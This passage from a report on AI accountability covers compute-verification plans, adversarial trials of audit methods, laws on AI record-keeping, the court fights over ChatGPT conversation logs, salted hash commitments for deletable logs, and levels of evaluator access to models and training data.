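Three broader plans combine such tools. Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive the auditor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, also makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres.

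| Plan | Main evidence against omissions | Where the checking takes place | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI overview | Network taps, with optional memory challenges | Isolated computers inside the operator's data centre | Draft design; some parts exist |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers: chip security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work | Secured chips on or off the site | Staff-based layers could start soonest |
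| Harack and colleagues | Commitments made by AI chips or by network hardware | A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard | Not ready today; feasible after about five years of serious effort |

The MIRI overview describes a setup that keeps confidential data inside the operator's building. At least three computers check the same data there, and no result leaves unless they agree. The computers come from different supply chains, with at least one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Both sides could guard a neutral data centre more easily, but sensitive data would have to be sent there.

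MIRI's optional memory challenges are meant to detect hidden work inside the building. The auditor requests random pieces of the data a machine is supposed to hold and times the responses, since fetching the data from elsewhere takes longer. The auditor can also fill the memory with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Engineers have run early experiments with this kind of memory wiping. According to the MIRI overview, nobody has yet shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The draft's section on compute accounting is still a placeholder.

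Baker and colleagues rely more on redundancy. They designed each layer so that, fully developed, it could verify compliance by itself. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would expose it. In practice the layers aren't fully independent, because an operator that controls the building might interfere with both the taps and the sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews depend less on the equipment. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and any of them might notice that a declaration omits a project they worked on. This protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work, or if a developer confines a secret project to a few loyal people.

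### How much evidence is enough

For an ordinary commercial audit, receipts and legal liability may be enough. The customer has a copy of the disputed conversation, a court can order the company to open its files, and employees can testify. A company risks far more by leaving out an entry than by keeping it. Few customers would pay for guards and network taps to rule out the omissions that could still go unnoticed.

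Those safeguards fail between rival states. A government that breaks a treaty can instruct its courts, silence its employees and choose the guards at its data centres. The other side holds no record of a secret training run, so it needs physical evidence from equipment it can inspect. The MIRI overview argues that total computing power is too coarse a measure, and that the evidence should identify every pass through a model.

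A regulator that limits training or internal use falls between the two cases. It can use courts and whistleblowers, but no customer has a receipt for the activity it wants to limit. Chip-hour accounts and protected whistleblowing would be a sensible start, with taps reserved for sites where a hidden run could do serious harm.

Adversarial trials would show how far each method can be trusted:

- For receipts, an independent team could delete entries from a live log, some at random and some chosen to avoid embarrassment, while auditors and customers look for the gaps.
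- For power sensors, operators who know how the detector works could try to hide training on many chips and several large models. The result should state how much work they hid at a fixed rate of false alarms.
- For the gateway, a team with full control of a small cluster could try to train an undeclared model and get the weights out past the taps and guards.
- Honest operators should go through the same audits with normal hardware faults, to show how often an innocent error looks like cheating.

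The last trial matters because a failed hash check doesn't reveal its cause. The MIRI overview warns that an agreement could collapse if one side treats every fault as a violation, and that the other side could cheat more easily if it could always blame a fault. The parties would also need to decide how much hidden computing is too much. The draft doesn't set that limit, and without it nobody can say whether 3,200 checks are enough.

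## Who must keep the records and who may read them

More complete records contain more information that somebody wants to keep private. A complete inference log includes every question that patients have asked a chatbot, and a full training manifest is close to a recipe for the model. The six views therefore differ again on who should read these records. Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves are meant to allow checks without any outsider reading the records, while supporters of direct access would show a few trusted auditors nearly everything. Meanwhile, legislators and judges have had to decide real cases, mostly without these tools.

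### What the law requires

Most current laws oblige a developer to write something down and allow an authority to ask for it.

| Law | Record | Applies from | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, for most systems until December 2027 at the latest | National authorities, on request |
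| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including the origin of the training data | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | The Commission and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Public summary of training content | The same dates | Anyone may read it; the Commission enforces it |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports | January 2026 | The public reads a redacted version; the state receives incident reports |
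| California AB 2013 | Web page describing the training datasets | January 2026 | Anyone may read it, but nobody gains a right to inspect the data |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | The state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar safety documents | January 2027; audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |

The EU, California and New York duties don't require tamper-evident records, in which hashes, signatures or outside timestamps would reveal a later change. Published accounts of the Illinois law mention no such requirement either. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors can't create this evidence retroactively, so a developer would need to begin publishing cryptographic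 commitments to its records in January 2027 to have a year of checkable history when the audits start.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years. If the state asks for that text in the fourth year, it can't tell whether the developer has rewritten the redacted parts. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full text alongside the redacted version would let the state check, and would take the developer very little extra work.

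The EU AI Act also requires only limited automatic logs. They must record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the database searched. A lawful log could therefore omit the prompts, seeds and settings needed for a replay. The rule covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. Even where the rule applies, a patient who complains in the eighth month may find that the operator has legally deleted the log.

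For general-purpose models, the Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an API, request source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are less useful to authors than to safety inspectors. Under the Commission's template for the public summary, large providers need to name only the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content, so a small blog probably won't appear. According to a recital of the Act, the Commission's AI Office also should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

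Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal parts of the model where appropriate (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). But the Code doesn't define what counts as sufficient.

### What developers disclose now

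Few developers have volunteered much about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five of these concern the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Together the companies earned 10 of a possible 65 points on these five indicators, and IBM earned five of those. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned none.

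The companies did somewhat better at disclosing how they obtained the data, averaging 31% over 12 indicators. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to advertise its model, which an auditor would need to know before trusting a benchmark score.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers made the test harder by adding 55 new indicators and tightening others. The scores describe models from 2025, before the Commission could enforce its rules. The index gives credit for a disclosure without establishing that it is true, so a company could earn the point for data size with a false number.

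Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which holds the detailed scores for Claude 4, shows how a developer justifies withholding information about its training data. Anthropic named its web crawler and explained how websites can opt out, but declined to give the data's size, languages or licensed sources, calling them proprietary. It added that naming licensed sources would not necessarily make development more responsible. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more, although IBM's models compete in a different market from ChatGPT.

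### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the case. The publishers wanted to use inference logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI held the only large collection of ChatGPT's replies, and it was deleting part of that collection every day.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was unprecedented and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and that the order stopped those deletions for consumer accounts and most API customers. The order didn't affect businesses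 with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts and replies. That exception matters more to an auditor than the order does, because a preservation order only covers logs that exist.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

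The parties then fought over who could read the older logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million but later wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

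Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 7, 2025. In December she refused to reconsider, holding that OpenAI had not shown how its users were at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could use the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and OpenAI's offer to run the search itself. OpenAI says it has complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material.

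I think the judges were right to insist on the whole sample. Matching conversations show that copying occurred, but calculating how often also requires the conversations that don't match. OpenAI itself later relied on that calculation in a filing of October 23, 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The company said its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The publishers can test this figure because they have the same sample. At the same rate, the 1.4 billion conversations they first asked for would contain about 1,700 cases, so lawyers can make the same result sound tiny or substantial.

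The rate also depends on the period the logs cover. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed would reveal little about how often the unfiltered model repeated articles.

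In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and had misdescribed collections of logs that were already searchable and stripped of personal details. They say this forced them to accept the sample of 20 million logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse the company of deleting conversation logs. These remain allegations. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* reports that, as of early November, the judge had not ruled on whether training on the articles was fair use.

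The preservation stipulation specified what OpenAI had to keep but didn't require a hash or an outside timestamp. If OpenAI had published a daily Merkle root and count of its conversations, both sides could have used a public random number to pick the sample and confirmed that nobody had steered the choice. Any later deletion would also have left a visible gap. The published roots and counts wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had better search tools than it admitted. For that, the publishers relied on an employee's sworn testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

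### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Auditors want logs kept for a long time, but European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need to. People can also ask a company to erase their data, subject to exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so the conflict remains.

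More frequent audits solve part of the problem. If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can sample from only about 8% of the year's traffic. An auditor who comes every 30 days can sample from all of it and sign the results before the operator deletes the text. This works for routine checks but not for the patient's dispute about two medicines, which may start long after the conversation.

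Even if a log keeps only plain hashes of a conversation, a reader can sometimes recover the text by hashing likely messages until one matches. A yes-or-no reply takes at most two guesses. Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take X with Y?" With 2,000 common medicines there are about 2 million possible pairs, and allowing 100 ways of phrasing the question gives 200 million candidates. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in a fifth of a second and find the patient's question.

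The remedy is the long random number that hides the contents of a commitment, known as a salt. The operator draws a new one for each entry:

c = H(r ‖ text)

Here r is the salt and c is the value that goes into the log. If r has 256 random bits, someone who guesses the question correctly can't confirm the guess without also finding r among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The salt has to stay secret, unlike a password salt, which is often stored beside the hash because its purpose is to make an attacker work on each password separately. Each entry also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one to open a conversation for a court would expose all the others to guessing.

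When a user asks for deletion, the operator destroys both the text and the salt but leaves c in the tree. The root doesn't change, so proofs for all the other entries still work. What someone can prove about the deleted entry depends on which of the text, the salt and c they still have.

| What survives | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Text and salt, held by the operator | The exact words, which an auditor can replay if the settings also survive |
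| Text and salt, held only by the user | The exact words, if the user chooses to show them |
| Text without the salt | Nothing, because nobody can connect the text with c |
| Only c | That an entry existed at that place in the log |

The second row suggests the operator should put the salt in the user's signed receipt. The patient could then delete the conversation from the company's servers and still prove what the chatbot said. To save storage, a company might derive every salt from one master key, but deleting a single salt would then achieve little, because anyone with the key could recompute it.

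Two weaknesses remain. If the log keeps the time and account number beside c, it still shows that a particular person used the service at a particular time, and European law may treat that as personal data. An operator could also destroy an embarrassing conversation and claim that the user asked for the deletion. The operator should therefore log each deletion with a request signed by the user. An auditor can then look for deletions that nobody requested, such as the deletion of an injured patient's conversation, which the patient is unlikely to have asked for.

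### The arguments over access

Developers have the strongest case for restricting access where a leak can't be reversed. No court order can make a competitor forget a training-data mixture it has read, or a stranger forget a patient's messages. But OpenAI's privacy argument also favoured OpenAI, because its proposed search would have let the company under suspicion select the evidence. Auditors object to that whatever the motive. They can accept tight limits on what they take away, but they must choose the sample themselves.

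Rights holders face a harder problem because an author can't name the file that contains a pirated copy of a book. A right to inspect listed documents is therefore of little use without a search tool. The secret salts that protect patients also stop authors from looking up a book's hash in a training manifest.

Privacy advocates question why anyone should read the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. Removing names doesn't fully protect these people, because a message about a rare illness in a small town can still identify its writer. The advocates' case is strongest against keeping everything indefinitely, as the May 2025 order required, and weaker against letting a few people read a fixed random sample under a protective order. Deleting all records also harms injured users, who are left with a screenshot that the company can dispute.

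### Between publication and secrecy

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, tried to replace the choice between open and closed with degrees of access. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Their three levels of access, taken from earlier work, apply to outside evaluators of closed models rather than to regulators.

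| Level | Training data the evaluator sees | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Minimal documentation | Replies only |
| AL2 | Descriptions of the data and evaluation results | Some internal values; fine-tuning |
| AL3 | The full data | Weights, activations and gradients |

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. Access to training data scored high for two risks, accidental exposure and helping a rival reconstruct the model's abilities. They rated permission to change the weights as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Even ordinary queries scored medium for theft, since an evaluator could use the replies to train a copy. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative.

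Past leaks justify some of the caution. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. To prevent such leaks, Hurel and colleagues recommend working environments from which nothing can be copied out, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. An auditor checking a training manifest could often start at AL2, with descriptions and hashes, and then request the text of only randomly selected batches.

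The scheme doesn't cover logs of users' conversations, where a leak would hurt people who belong to neither side, but the same levels of access would suit those logs. Everyone could see the daily root and the number of entries. An auditor could see salted hashes, times and settings, and could read a random sample of the text, with names removed, on a machine that exports only agreed results. In the OpenAI case, both sides could have searched the 20 million conversations on such a machine, with a neutral expert approving each export.

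A room where outside auditors inspect training data would need its own append-only log of every command, with a copy for each side. In 2024 The New York Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a machine the company had supplied for the publishers to review its training data. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested had wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again. Such a log would have shown which account was right.
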